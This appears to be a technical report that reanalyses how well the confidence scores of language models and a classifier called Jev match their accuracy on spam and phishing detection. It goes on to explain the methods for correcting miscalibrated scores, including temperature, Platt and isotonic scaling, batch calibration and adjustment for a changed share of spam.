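Deußer and colleagues included SMS Spam, a public collection of 5,574 text messages, in their comparison of Jev 1.13.0, Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each model answered one yes/no question per message, so ECE measures the gap between P(spam) and the observed share of spam.

To judge these ECEs, one needs the error rates, but the study gives F1 scores instead. With TP for the number of spam messages a model caught and E for its errors of both kinds,

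F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E), so E = 2TP × (1 − F1) / F1

This collection is usually reported to contain 747 spam messages, or 13.4% of the total. For each model, TP is between 747 − E, if every error was a missed spam message, and 747, if every error was a false alarm. The last three columns below are therefore estimates.

| Model | F1 | ECE | Errors (estimate) | Error rate (estimate) | ECE / error rate (estimate) |
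|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 0.938 | 0.033 | 87–99 | 1.6–1.8% | 1.9–2.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.940 | 0.006 | 85–95 | 1.5–1.7% | 0.35–0.40 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.902 | 0.021 | 133–162 | 2.4–2.9% | 0.7–0.9 |

Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was more than five times Qwen's, although the two were equally accurate for practical purposes. Their F1 scores differed by 0.002, which is much smaller than the width of the 95% interval for Jev's score (0.924 to 0.950).

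A model that gave every label 100% confidence would have an ECE equal to its error rate. Qwen's ECE was well below its error rate. Gemma's was about 80% of its error rate, as one would expect from a model that is nearly certain of every label. If Gemma was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 0.995, compared with an accuracy of about 0.974.

Underconfidence must account for at least 0.015 of Jev's ECE of 0.033, because overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the error rate, which is at most 0.018 here.

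Either of two errors could have produced the whole 0.033. Jev may have given legitimate messages an average P(spam) of about 0.04 when almost none of the messages with such low scores were spam. Or it may have given real spam an average of about 0.75 when nearly all the messages with such scores were spam. The first error is harmless at any ordinary cutoff, but the second would let a lot of spam past a filter that blocks at 0.9. Both fit Jev's behaviour on other yes/no questions, where its probabilities were too low when half the answers were yes and too high when yes was rare. The published charts don't show which error occurred here because they pool several datasets, but the raw responses, which are public, would.

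### Phishing emails without the message text

In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026) tested Jev 1.13 and three language models on 1,500 emails, 740 of them phishing. For each email, the models received the sender's address, the subject line, the length in words, an urgency score, a count of spelling errors, and whether there was a link or an attachment, but not the body.

Each of the three language models wrote a label, then a confidence between 0 and 1, then a short reason. Malik and colleagues converted the confidence to P(phishing) and calculated ECE over ten bins. The last two columns are calculated from their figures. The average confidence is accuracy plus ECE, which assumes that the model was too confident at every confidence level.

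| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | ECE / error rate | Average confidence (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 79.67% | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.78 | 0.956 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 78.93% | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.77 | 0.951 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.20% | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.77 | 0.945 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.84% | 0.218 | 0.232 | 0.80 | 0.946 |

Each model's ECE was 77% to 80% of what it would have been if the model had been completely certain of every label. Under the same assumption, the average confidence of the wrong labels must have been at least 0.77 to 0.80, depending on the model. The true figure was probably higher. For example, if Jev's right labels had an average confidence of 0.97, its wrong ones averaged about 0.90. A security team that sent only low-confidence emails to an analyst would therefore miss most of the mistakes.

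The Brier scores look little better. A filter that ignored the emails and always returned the base rate would score 0.25 on this dataset. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.232, which is barely better, although 73% of its labels were correct.

The prompt may have contributed to the overconfidence, because it illustrated the required format with a sample answer that had the label "phishing" and a confidence of 0.95. The estimated average confidence of all three language models is within 0.006 of that number. The models may have copied it, or they may tend to give 0.95 anyway, as language models often do. Running the test again with a different number in the sample would help distinguish these explanations.

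Jev's mistakes were mostly false alarms. Its precision and recall imply that it caught 725 of the 740 phishing emails but also flagged 290 of the 760 legitimate ones. Its "legitimate" labels were right 97% of the time, but its "phishing" labels only 71%. If nearly all of its calibration error came from the flagged emails, Jev gave those emails an average P(phishing) of about 0.95. The other three models also made more false alarms than misses, since their recall was higher than their precision.

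Malik and colleagues ran each model once and warn against drawing strong conclusions from the small difference in ECE between Jev and Nemotron. The difference in accuracy, eleven emails out of 1,500, is also small enough to be due to chance.

### Was Jev's confidence a probability?

There is a further problem with Jev's figures. When Jev chooses between options, it returns a probability for each option and a separate confidence value. Deußer and colleagues give the formula from Jev's documentation. With K options and a top probability of p,

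confidence = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1)

For two options, Jev's confidence score is 2p − 1, where p is the probability it gives the more likely label. The score is 0 when the two labels are equally likely and 1 when Jev gives one label a probability of 1, so it isn't the chance that the label is right. A label with a probability of 0.75 has a confidence of 0.50.

Malik and colleagues write that they converted Jev's label and confidence "in the same way" as the language models' written confidence. If they used the rescaled value, an email that Jev called phishing with a probability of 0.55 went into the calculation with P(phishing) = 0.10. Their description suggests that they did use it, but elsewhere they refer to "the reported confidence or probability", so the study's scripts would be needed to confirm this.

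Jev was overconfident in either case. Let r be 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. If the study treated 2p − 1 as a probability, then

Brier score − error rate = average of 4(1 − p)(r − p)

For a calibrated model, r − p averages zero at every value of p, so the Brier score would be about the same as the error rate. Jev's Brier score was 0.170 and its error rate was 0.203, so the right-hand side is negative. This means p was too high, at least on an average that gives more weight to less certain answers.

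Jev's first place on calibration is less certain. If the recorded values were rescaled and too high at every level, with an average of 0.956, then the underlying probabilities averaged 0.978 and the correct ECE would be about 0.181. That is worse than Nemotron's 0.162 and about the same as Gemini's 0.183.

### Why the two results differ

Even the lowest ECE on phishing emails was almost five times the highest on text messages, but the error rates on the emails were also much higher. Gemma was wrong on fewer than 3% of the text messages, so overconfidence could not have raised its ECE above 0.03. The ratio of its ECE to its error rate was about the same as for the four models on phishing emails. An ECE of 0.2 instead of 0.02 can therefore result from a harder task rather than a stronger tendency toward overconfidence.

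However, difficulty doesn't explain why the same version of Jev was underconfident on many text messages and overconfident on phishing emails. One study asked for a probability of "yes", while the other asked for a choice between two labels. Deußer and colleagues found that these two kinds of probability behave differently in Jev, and that its choice probabilities were usually too high.

The models made so many mistakes on phishing emails because the message text was missing, but a classifier can be calibrated without it. An email from an unfamiliar sender with a link and an urgent subject line could be phishing or a genuine payment reminder. If 70% of such emails are phishing, a filter given only those features can't be right more than 70% of the time, but it can still be calibrated by returning a confidence of 0.70. The four models apparently didn't lower their confidence enough to account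 for the missing text.

The phishing results would probably look worse in a real inbox, because almost half the test emails were phishing, and such a high share favors models that raise many false alarms. If 10% of emails were phishing, and Jev's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, only 22% of the emails it flagged would be phishing, compared with 71% in the test. If its confidence scores also stayed the same, it would be about three times as overconfident about flagged emails. Of the text messages, 13.4% were spam, which is closer to what a filter might face in practice.

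The methods of obtaining the scores also differed. Qwen's and Gemma's scores came from token probabilities, while Nemotron, Gemini and Llama generated theirs as text. Cook and Song found that the choice of method alone can change a model's ECE considerably. No published test has run the same model on both datasets with both kinds of score.

### Phishing links scored by label alone

Some studies that appear to measure a model's confidence measure only its labels. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta on 10,000 web addresses, half of them phishing. It reports AUROC for separating phishing from legitimate addresses and includes curves meant to show how the models behave at different cutoffs.

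The prompt allowed only two answers, 0 for phishing and 1 for legitimate. The AUROC equals the accuracy to four decimal places for all three models, both with and without examples in the prompt. This is what happens when a score can take only two values. Let TPR be the share of phishing addresses the model caught and TNR the share of legitimate ones it cleared. If pairs with the same label count as half a success, then

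AUROC = TPR × TNR + ½[TPR(1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR)TNR] = ½(TPR + TNR)

When half the addresses are phishing, ½(TPR + TNR) is also the accuracy. The curves have only one point between their two ends, so there was no cutoff to vary. The benchmark measures how often the models were right but contains no information about their calibration.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also tested samples of 1,000 addresses with fewer phishing links. The results show how reliable a label without a confidence score is when phishing is rare. The table covers one sample with 1% phishing, classified with no examples in the prompt. Its last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and average recall.

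| Model | Accuracy and AUROC, half phishing | Phishing caught, of 10 | Legitimate flagged, of 990 | Flagged addresses that were phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.875 | 8 | 81 | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.876 | 9 | 118 | 7% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.891 | 9 | 35 | 20% |

Anyone who treated "phishing" as certain would be wrong at least four times in five. The shares in the last column are rough because the sample has only ten phishing addresses.

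The recall column in the benchmark's main table matches the share of legitimate addresses that each model cleared. It is labeled as an average over both classes, but in a balanced sample that average would equal the accuracy, and it doesn't. Although Grok's recall is listed as 0.97, it missed about 950 of the 5,000 phishing addresses, or 19%, according to counts in the same study. GPT-4o missed 863 and Claude 608.

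Adding six examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 0.905 for GPT-4o, 0.925 for Claude and 0.941 for Grok. With the examples, Grok missed fewer phishing addresses (248) but flagged more legitimate ones (about 350, up from about 130).

### The label that deserves less confidence

Labels alone can still show where overconfidence is likely. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025) tested six language models from 2023 and 2024 on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate text messages. The prompt called for only a label, "Spam" or "Ham" (legitimate). The table below omits one model, Llama 2 13B, because its figures contradict one another. The last two columns follow from the first two and the equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages.

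| Model | Spam caught | Legitimate messages cleared | "Spam" labels that were right | "Legitimate" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek 236B | 84.6% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 86.5% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 92.0% | 83.2% | 84.5% | 91.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.4% | 63.4% | 72.7% | 96.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 98.4% | 47.4% | 65.2% | 96.7% |

Llama 2 70B caught nearly all the spam because it labeled most messages as spam, including more than half of the legitimate ones. GPT-4 almost never flagged a legitimate message but missed one spam message in seven.

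If each model had attached 95% confidence to every label, GPT-4 would have been underconfident when it answered "spam" and overconfident when it answered "legitimate". Llama 2 70B would have been overconfident by 30 percentage points about "spam" and slightly underconfident about "legitimate". Describing a model simply as overconfident or underconfident at spam detection can hide these opposite errors. A user who wants to delete spam automatically needs to know how well calibrated the model is when it answers "spam", while one who wants to trust the inbox needs to know the same about "legitimate".

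These tendencies depend partly on the prompt. Salman and Basta found that prompts which worked for one model often worked badly for another, and that the smaller models were more sensitive to wording. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 92.8% to 97.2%, but did not improve every model.

### A low ECE for GPT-4

Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025) report a much lower ECE for phishing in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*. They tested three models on five email collections. They gave GPT-4 only instructions, gave Llama 3 8B instructions and three examples, and fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a later relative of BERT, on labelled emails.

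| Model | Error rate | ECE | ECE / error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.4% | 0.030 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.5% | 0.034 | 0.76 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 6.2% | 0.043 | 0.69 |

Ganiuly and Smaiyl conclude that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy best. It had the lowest ECE of the three models, but it also made the fewest mistakes. If it had reported complete certainty in every answer, its ECE would have been 0.034, only slightly worse than its actual ECE. The models rank in the opposite order when ECE is measured relative to error rate.

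Ganiuly and Smaiyl also used labelled emails to adjust the confidence scores before measuring ECE, so the scores are not zero-shot, even though GPT-4's labels are. The adjustment was temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds by one number fitted to the labelled emails. The study doesn't report the raw scores, which may have been worse calibrated.

One possible reason so much error remained after the correction is that the fitted number could not exceed 2. At that limit, a written confidence of 0.99 falls to 0.91, but a confidence of exactly 1 does not change. If GPT-4 often wrote "1.0", the method could not lower those scores.

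The study combines ECE with two other measures in a trustworthiness index. The first is how much F1 varies between five runs, and the second is how often the label stays the same after the researchers paraphrase an email. The index is

1 − [0.5 × ECE + 0.2 × variation + 0.3 × (1 − robustness)]

DeBERTa's published index is 0.937, but its published components give 0.927. GPT-4's published variation of 0.010 would mean that its F1 typically moved by about ten percentage points between runs, which is hard to reconcile with nearly fixed outputs and an average F1 of 0.96. Because the ECE figures come from the same table as these errors, they are weak evidence too.

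### Wrong labels and altered messages

All of these measurements rely on the dataset's labels being correct. If a filter is always right and always certain, but 1% of the labels are wrong, its measured ECE is 0.01, which is higher than Qwen's ECE on SMS Spam. At such low error rates, a few dozen wrong labels could change the ranking of the models.

In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) list a noise level of 3% for this collection of 5,570 text messages. They introduced those errors on purpose, replacing the original labels with the output of simple automatic rules, to test methods for finding wrong labels. The 3% therefore doesn't measure the quality of the original labels.

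The models' results suggest that fewer than 3% of the original labels are wrong. An error rate of 3% would mean about 167 wrong labels. A model that classified those messages correctly would disagree with the dataset at least that many times, but Qwen disagreed only 85 to 95 times. The rate could be 3% only if Qwen made many of the same mistakes, for example because it had seen the labels in training.

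Label errors are a greater concern for the phishing emails. Malik and colleagues took their dataset from an individual contributor on Kaggle and found no record of how the labels were assigned. Their script also counted every label other than "1", "true", "yes" or "phishing" as legitimate, including any that were blank or misspelled. Bad labels may explain some of the overconfidence, but to account for all of the calibration error, about one label in six would have to be wrong in Jev's case and more than one in five in Llama's.

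Careful labelling does not remove the problem entirely. Ganiuly and Smaiyl had two people label every email in SecureMail 2025, one of the five collections in their study. The two people's agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.91, where 0 is agreement at the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a balanced collection, a kappa of 0.91 means that they disagreed on about 4.5% of the emails before settling their differences, which is more than GPT-4's overall error rate. High confidence in either label is questionable on emails where people disagree, even if it matches the label they finally chose.

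Researchers also change the messages before testing. Ganiuly and Smaiyl replaced every link with a placeholder, which removed addresses that might have identified an email as phishing. Zhang and colleagues studied messages that conventional trained classifiers misclassified. They had a language model write more messages so that spam and legitimate texts were equal in number, and they removed common words such as "the".

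Balancing a dataset in this way changes what a calibrated score means. A spam score of 0.80 that is correct when half the messages are spam corresponds to a probability of only about 38% at the original share of 13.4%. A score that passes a calibration test on the balanced version could be far too high for the original messages. Zhang and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their results neither support nor contradict the claim that zero-shot models are overconfident. Their results show that even simple classifiers can reach an error rate on these messages so low that the researchers used half the data for testing to have enough mistakes to study.

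Another weakness is that Deußer and colleagues counted every copy of duplicated texts. They found 1,911 duplicates across 17 of their datasets but don't state how many came from SMS Spam. If a spam message appears five times and a model gets it wrong with high confidence, that one error counts five times toward the ECE. Any duplicates in SMS Spam make the effective number of messages smaller than 5,574 and the ECE less certain than the sample size suggests.

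### Test messages seen in training

SMS Spam has been public since 2011, so all the models in these studies, which are much newer, may have seen its messages together with their labels. Deußer and colleagues note that they can't rule this out for Jev, whose training data are secret. Their checks for memorised answers covered exam questions but not spam. Salman and Basta's messages include SMS Spam, so the same problem applies to GPT-4 and the other models they tested.

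As with exam questions, memorisation would lower the measured ECE. Suppose a filter labels new messages with a confidence of 0.99 and is right 95% of the time, which gives an ECE of 0.04. If it has memorised half the test set and answers that half correctly with near certainty, its measured error rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and its ECE falls to about 0.02. The ratio of ECE to error rate barely changes, from 0.80 to 0.78. Dividing by the error rate therefore partly protects against this distortion, and such memorisation would not easily explain why Qwen's ratio was so much lower than Gemma's.

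Some evidence suggests that GPT-4 did not depend on memorised emails. Its F1 was 0.972 on SecureMail, which Ganiuly and Smaiyl collected in 2025, long after GPT-4's release, compared with 0.950 and 0.957 on the older public collections CSDMC2010 and Enron-Spam. If memorisation had helped much, GPT-4 should have scored higher on the older collections. The comparison is not conclusive, because the collections differ in difficulty and some SecureMail messages came from open repositories, which may have included older emails.

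Even without memorisation, results on old spam may not hold for new spam. Salman and Basta trained several filters on older messages and tested them on recent ones. The conventional filters became much less accurate, while a fine-tuned language model lost far less accuracy. Salman and Basta did not measure whether the language model's confidence fell too. A filter calibrated on SMS Spam becomes overconfident if its accuracy drops on new spam but its confidence stays the same. A test on messages that arrived after a model's release, labelled by their recipients, would check for both memorisation and changes in spam.

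## Correcting the scores

A user who has some labelled messages can correct a classifier's scores without changing the model, by fitting a function that converts each old score to a new one. Zero-shot classifiers often give scores that are too extreme and that lean towards one label. Temperature scaling, the best-known method, makes scores less extreme but can't remove the lean. Platt scaling adds an intercept, which can remove the lean as well. A few dozen labels are often enough for either method, but a correction fitted on one kind of text can make the scores worse on another.

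### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

Temperature and Platt scaling both work on the log-odds of a score s:

L = ln(s / (1 − s))

A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a score of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T:

new P(spam) = σ(L / T)

To find T, a program tries many values on the labelled messages and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. With T = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82. Dividing the log-odds by T never changes their sign, because T is positive, so no score crosses 0.5 and every label stays the same. If a model is biased towards "spam" and gives 0.80 to messages that are equally likely to be spam or legitimate, T = 3 lowers their score to 0.61, but the filter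 still labels them spam.

Platt scaling fits a slope a and an intercept b:

new P(spam) = σ(aL + b)

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling where a = 1/T and b = 0. The table compares temperature scaling at T = 3 with a Platt correction that has the same slope (a = 1/3) and an intercept of b = −0.46.

| Original P(spam) | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
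| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The intercept moves the ambiguous messages from 0.80 to 0.50. This changes the label of the message at 0.70, so Platt scaling can also change accuracy. Scaling removes the lean only if the user applies it to P(spam). Some studies apply it to the confidence in the chosen label instead. A "spam" label and a "legitimate" label with the same confidence then get the same corrected confidence, although one may be wrong much more often.

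Isotonic regression doesn't assume any formula. It fits a step function that never falls as the score rises:

1. Sort the labelled messages by score and calculate the share of spam at each score.
2. Wherever a higher score has a lower share of spam than the score before it, merge the two groups and use their combined share.
3. Repeat until the shares no longer fall anywhere.

Suppose 3 of 5 messages scored 0.6 are spam, but only 2 of 5 scored 0.7 are. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and returns 5/10 = 0.5 for both scores. Histogram binning is a simpler, related method that sorts scores into bins and returns the share of spam in each bin.

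Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it also fits chance patterns. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compared the methods on Laya, a published classifier that, like Jev, returns probabilities instead of text. Isotonic regression had an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on the items used to fit it, but 0.108 on new items. For the smallest group of questions, which had 25 items, it returned exactly 0 or 1 every time. Khan and Misri recommend limiting its output to between 0.02 and 0.98.

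Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and Platt scaling with a positive slope never reverse the order of two P(spam) scores, although isotonic regression can create ties. The AUROC for separating spam from legitimate mail therefore stays about the same. Histogram binning can reverse the order if a higher bin contains a smaller share of spam than a lower one. If a genuine delivery notice and a fake one both score 0.97, their scores will still be equal after any of these corrections. For the same reason, as Bista and colleagues point out, these methods can't create new cutoffs when a model gives only a handful of distinct scores.

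### A written "1.0"

Temperature scaling can't lower a written score of "1.0", because its log-odds are infinite and remain so after division by T. The usual remedy is to replace 1 with a number slightly below it before scaling. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses 0.999999, which has log-odds of 13.8.

The choice of this number affects how much the other scores change. Suppose a filter's labels are right 90% of the time when it gives a score of 1.0. If the user replaces 1 with 0.999999, T must be about 6.3 to bring that score down to 0.90, but the same T lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.61. If the user replaces 1 with 0.99, a T of about 2.1 is enough, and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.80. Platt scaling has the same problem, though its intercept can partly compensate.

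Khan and Misri had a similar problem at the other end of the scale, because many of their saved probabilities were exactly zero. For questions with at least eleven options, the fitted temperature was 4.20 when they replaced zeros with 0.000000001 and 2.25 when they used 0.00005. The ECE after correction was almost the same, so the change in temperature had largely compensated for the change in replacement value. A published temperature is therefore of little use without the replacement value used to fit it.

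Isotonic regression and histogram binning avoid the problem because they don't use log-odds. They treat "1.0" like any other score and replace it with how often it was right. If the filter is right on 90 of 100 messages it scored "1.0", the new score is 0.90. Both methods therefore suit written confidence, provided there are enough labels for each common value.

Wang and colleagues addressed a related mistake in their 2024 paper on written probabilities. Standard software for temperature scaling expects a network's raw outputs, called logits, and converts them to probabilities with a function called softmax. If a user enters probabilities instead, the software converts them a second time. With two labels, written probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.73 and 0.27, and no score can exceed 0.731 before the temperature is applied. In a test on film reviews, the fitted temperature was 0.31.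 A temperature below 1 normally indicates that a model is underconfident, but this model was overconfident.

Their solution is to take the logarithm of each written probability first and use it in place of the missing logit:

new P(k) = p(k)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

Here p(k) is the written probability of label k, and the sum runs over all labels. With two labels, the formula is the same as dividing the log-odds by T. It also makes the results sum to one when the written probabilities do not. It doesn't fix a written 1.0, because 1 and 0 stay 1 and 0 at any temperature.

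The table shows the fitted temperatures, with the ECE before and after correction.

| Task | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | T = 1.12; 0.037 → 0.031 | T = 0.64; 0.052 → 0.010 | T = 1.39; 0.034 → 0.018 |
| Emotions, 6 labels | T = 1.26; 0.071 → 0.033 | T = 0.83; 0.078 → 0.039 | T = 1.75; 0.169 → 0.049 |
| User requests, 60 labels | T = 1.53; 0.145 → 0.072 | T = 1.67; 0.111 → 0.078 | T = 1.65; 0.153 → 0.100 |

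ECE fell in all nine cases, but Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 to 5,000 labelled texts per task to fit each temperature. Claude 3 Sonnet's scores had to be sharpened on film reviews and softened on user requests, so the temperature fitted to either task would have made its scores worse on the other. On emotions, the correction halved its ECE but worsened its log loss from 2.11 to 2.30.

### Extreme scores or a lean

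Researchers disagree about how well temperature scaling works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classifiers, calls it the simplest and most effective correction, citing Guo and colleagues' work on neural networks. Estienne and colleagues found it often ineffective for language models. They tested Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B on five classification tasks with between 2 and 77 labels. Before correction, the models' log loss was often higher than that of a classifier that ignores the text and returns the base rates. On the 77-label task, it was 2.24 times as high for Llama and 3.62 times as high for Qwen.

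Estienne and colleagues compared temperature scaling with a version that adds an intercept β for each label:

new P(k) is proportional to exp(α ln p(k) + β(k))

For Llama, the version with intercepts was clearly better than temperature scaling, and intercepts alone fell in between. Qwen's results were mostly similar. Estienne and colleagues conclude that much of the error came from a mismatch between the real label frequencies and those the model's scores seem to reflect.

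A further experiment by Estienne and colleagues helps to explain the disagreement. When they first fine-tuned the models on labelled examples, temperature scaling became the best correction. Fine-tuning had apparently removed the lean and left only scores that were too extreme. Guo and colleagues also studied networks trained on labelled examples of the task, so their advice suits fine-tuned BERT better than a zero-shot filter. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports another case where temperature scaling was generally ineffective, in models that revise computer code. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning did about equally well there.

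A single temperature can also fail because different kinds of question can need different corrections. Khan and Misri tested Laya on 1,065 synthetic texts labelled by a language model. Laya was overconfident by 22 percentage points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. A single temperature of 2.43 raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173 because it lowered scores that were already too low. Separate temperatures of 4.20 and 0.75 for these two groups, along with one for each of two smaller groups, reduced the ECE to 0.039. A spam filter that also sorts mail by topic should therefore have a separate correction for each question.

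### How many labels are enough

Khan and Misri also varied the number of labelled items. They measured ECE in each of Laya's four groups of questions and took the average, which was 0.143 before correction. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.089 with 10 labels per group and to 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling needed 20 labels per group to cut the uncorrected average by at least 35%, histogram binning needed 40 and isotonic regression needed 80. Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at 40 labels per group and reached 0.046 with 320.

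These figures come from one model and one set of synthetic texts, but other studies found similar results. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested isotonic regression and Platt scaling on mathematics questions. Fifty labelled examples were enough for a large improvement, though two collections of school problems needed more before the gains became stable. Estienne and colleagues found that corrections with intercepts brought large gains overall, even with the smallest training sets, which ranged from 32 labelled examples for sentiment to 154 for the task with 77 classes.

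If 2% of mail is spam, 100 randomly chosen messages contain about two spam messages, far too few to show how the filter scores spam. The user can instead label 50 spam and 50 legitimate messages, fit the correction on those, and then adjust for the true share of spam. This works if the chosen messages are typical of their class. Spam taken only from the filter's own spam folder is not typical, because it leaves out the spam the filter missed.

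Fitting a correction also takes fewer labels than checking it. With a few dozen messages, chance alone can produce a large ECE, so a user who fits a temperature on 40 labels cannot measure precisely how well the correction works.

### Corrections that need no labels

A model's bias towards one label can show up in its answer when it is given nothing to classify. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used such answers to correct GPT-3's scores without labelled data beyond the examples in its prompt. In one test, the prompt contained a negative and a positive film review, followed by "N/A" in place of a third. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, where an unbiased model would have given 50%.

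The method divides each label's probability by the probability that the label gets on the empty input. After rescaling,

new P(k) = [p(k) / p₀(k)] / Σ [p(j) / p₀(j)]

where p₀ is the model's answer to the empty input. A review with a 60% probability of being positive falls to 48% and becomes negative. With two labels, this is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept chosen without labels. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the answers to three empty inputs. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

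In "Calibrate Before Use", Zhao and colleagues compare their method to zeroing a weighing scale and say that its goal is different from matching confidence to accuracy, which is what this report means by calibration. Because the method has a slope of 1, it can't soften scores that are too extreme on both sides.

Later methods replaced the empty input, which can itself cause bias. For example, when a model judges whether an answer follows from a question and both are "N/A", it tends to predict that the answer follows because the two texts match (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023). One alternative uses random words from unlabelled texts, but it also failed on such tasks. *Batch Calibration*, the 2023 paper, instead averages the model's probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled messages and uses that average as p₀. On 13 classification tasks, with one example in the prompt, this gave Google's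 PaLM 2 models higher average accuracy than the earlier methods.

Batch calibration is risky for spam because it pushes the predicted labels towards equal shares. Suppose a good filter gives an average P(spam) of 0.05 in an inbox with little spam. Batch calibration divides P(spam) by 0.05 and P(legitimate) by 0.95, which multiplies the odds of spam by 19. A message with a score of 0.10 then rises to 0.68, and the filter flags it. Estienne and colleagues note that methods which use empty or random inputs also assume equally common labels. They add that knowing the true shares is enough to estimate an intercept without labelled texts. One way is to choose the intercept so that the corrected P(spam) averages 0.02 if 2% of the mail is spam.

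No method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled messages alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two cases that look identical without labels. For example, two inboxes could have the same messages and the same scores, but a certain kind of newsletter could be unwanted 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. A correction without labels has to give that newsletter the same probability of being unwanted in both inboxes, so it must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

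### A correction trained on other tasks

Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal trained a single correction, CalibFormer, for use with new models and new tasks (*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, October 2026). CalibFormer is a small neural network with 0.61 million parameters that learns from a language model's answers to the labelled examples in its prompt.

The language model predicts each example's label from the examples before it. CalibFormer then receives five numbers for each prediction:

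- the probabilities of the model's first and second choices
- whether the previous prediction was right
- the probability that the model gave to the previous example's true label, and the squared error of that probability

CalibFormer uses this record to estimate the chance that the model's label for the new text is right. It isn't given the text, so it can't learn the subject matter of its training tasks. Dhar and colleagues trained it on three open-weight models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks, including toxicity detection and the choice of software tools. The table shows the average of a version of ECE that needs no bins, measured with randomly chosen examples in the prompt. The third column gives the results for the better of two ways to fit a temperature to the same examples.

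| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

The Gemini figures cover only four tasks. CalibFormer had the lowest average ECE for all four models, but temperature scaling achieved most of the improvement for three of them. On toxic comments, the task most like spam filtering, CalibFormer lowered Gemma's ECE from 0.152 to 0.059 and Phi's from 0.199 to 0.090. It occasionally made good scores slightly worse; for example, Qwen's ECE on one task rose from 0.049 to 0.054.

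CalibFormer needs labelled examples. Without them, it has no record of right and wrong predictions, and three of its five inputs are fixed placeholder values. Dhar and colleagues also trained it only on predictions that followed at least five labelled examples, and their tests used at least three. Someone with five or ten labelled messages could therefore use it, but it can't correct the scores of a strictly zero-shot filter.

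CalibFormer also needs label probabilities, which some hosted models do not return. In a test with Phi-4-mini, it still worked well when Dhar and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 20 sampled answers, though this requires the model to generate 20 answers for each message instead of one.

### Adjusting for a changed base rate

A score that is calibrated on a test set will be wrong in an inbox with a different share of spam. If the user knows both shares, the correction is simple. With π for the share of spam in the test set and π′ for the share in the inbox,

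new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a filter gives a message a 0.9 probability of being spam, and this score is calibrated on a test set that is half spam, but only 2% of the mail in the inbox is spam. The score's odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The overall odds of spam are 1 in the test set and 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 in the inbox, so the corrected odds are 9 × 0.0204 / 1 = 0.184, which is a probability of 0.184 / 1.184 = 0.155. About 85% of inbox messages that score 0.9 are therefore legitimate. A message needs a score of 0.998 to have a 0.9 probability of being spam in this inbox.

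This correction adds the same amount to every message's log-odds, here −3.9, so it changes the scores and labels but not the ranking. It assumes that spam and legitimate mail each look the same in the test set and the inbox, and that only their proportions differ. It also requires the original scores to be calibrated. If only 80% of the test messages scored at 0.9 were spam, the true probability for such messages in the inbox would be 0.075, about half of what the formula gives. Raw zero-shot scores usually aren't calibrated, so the user needs to calibrate them on labelled messages first.

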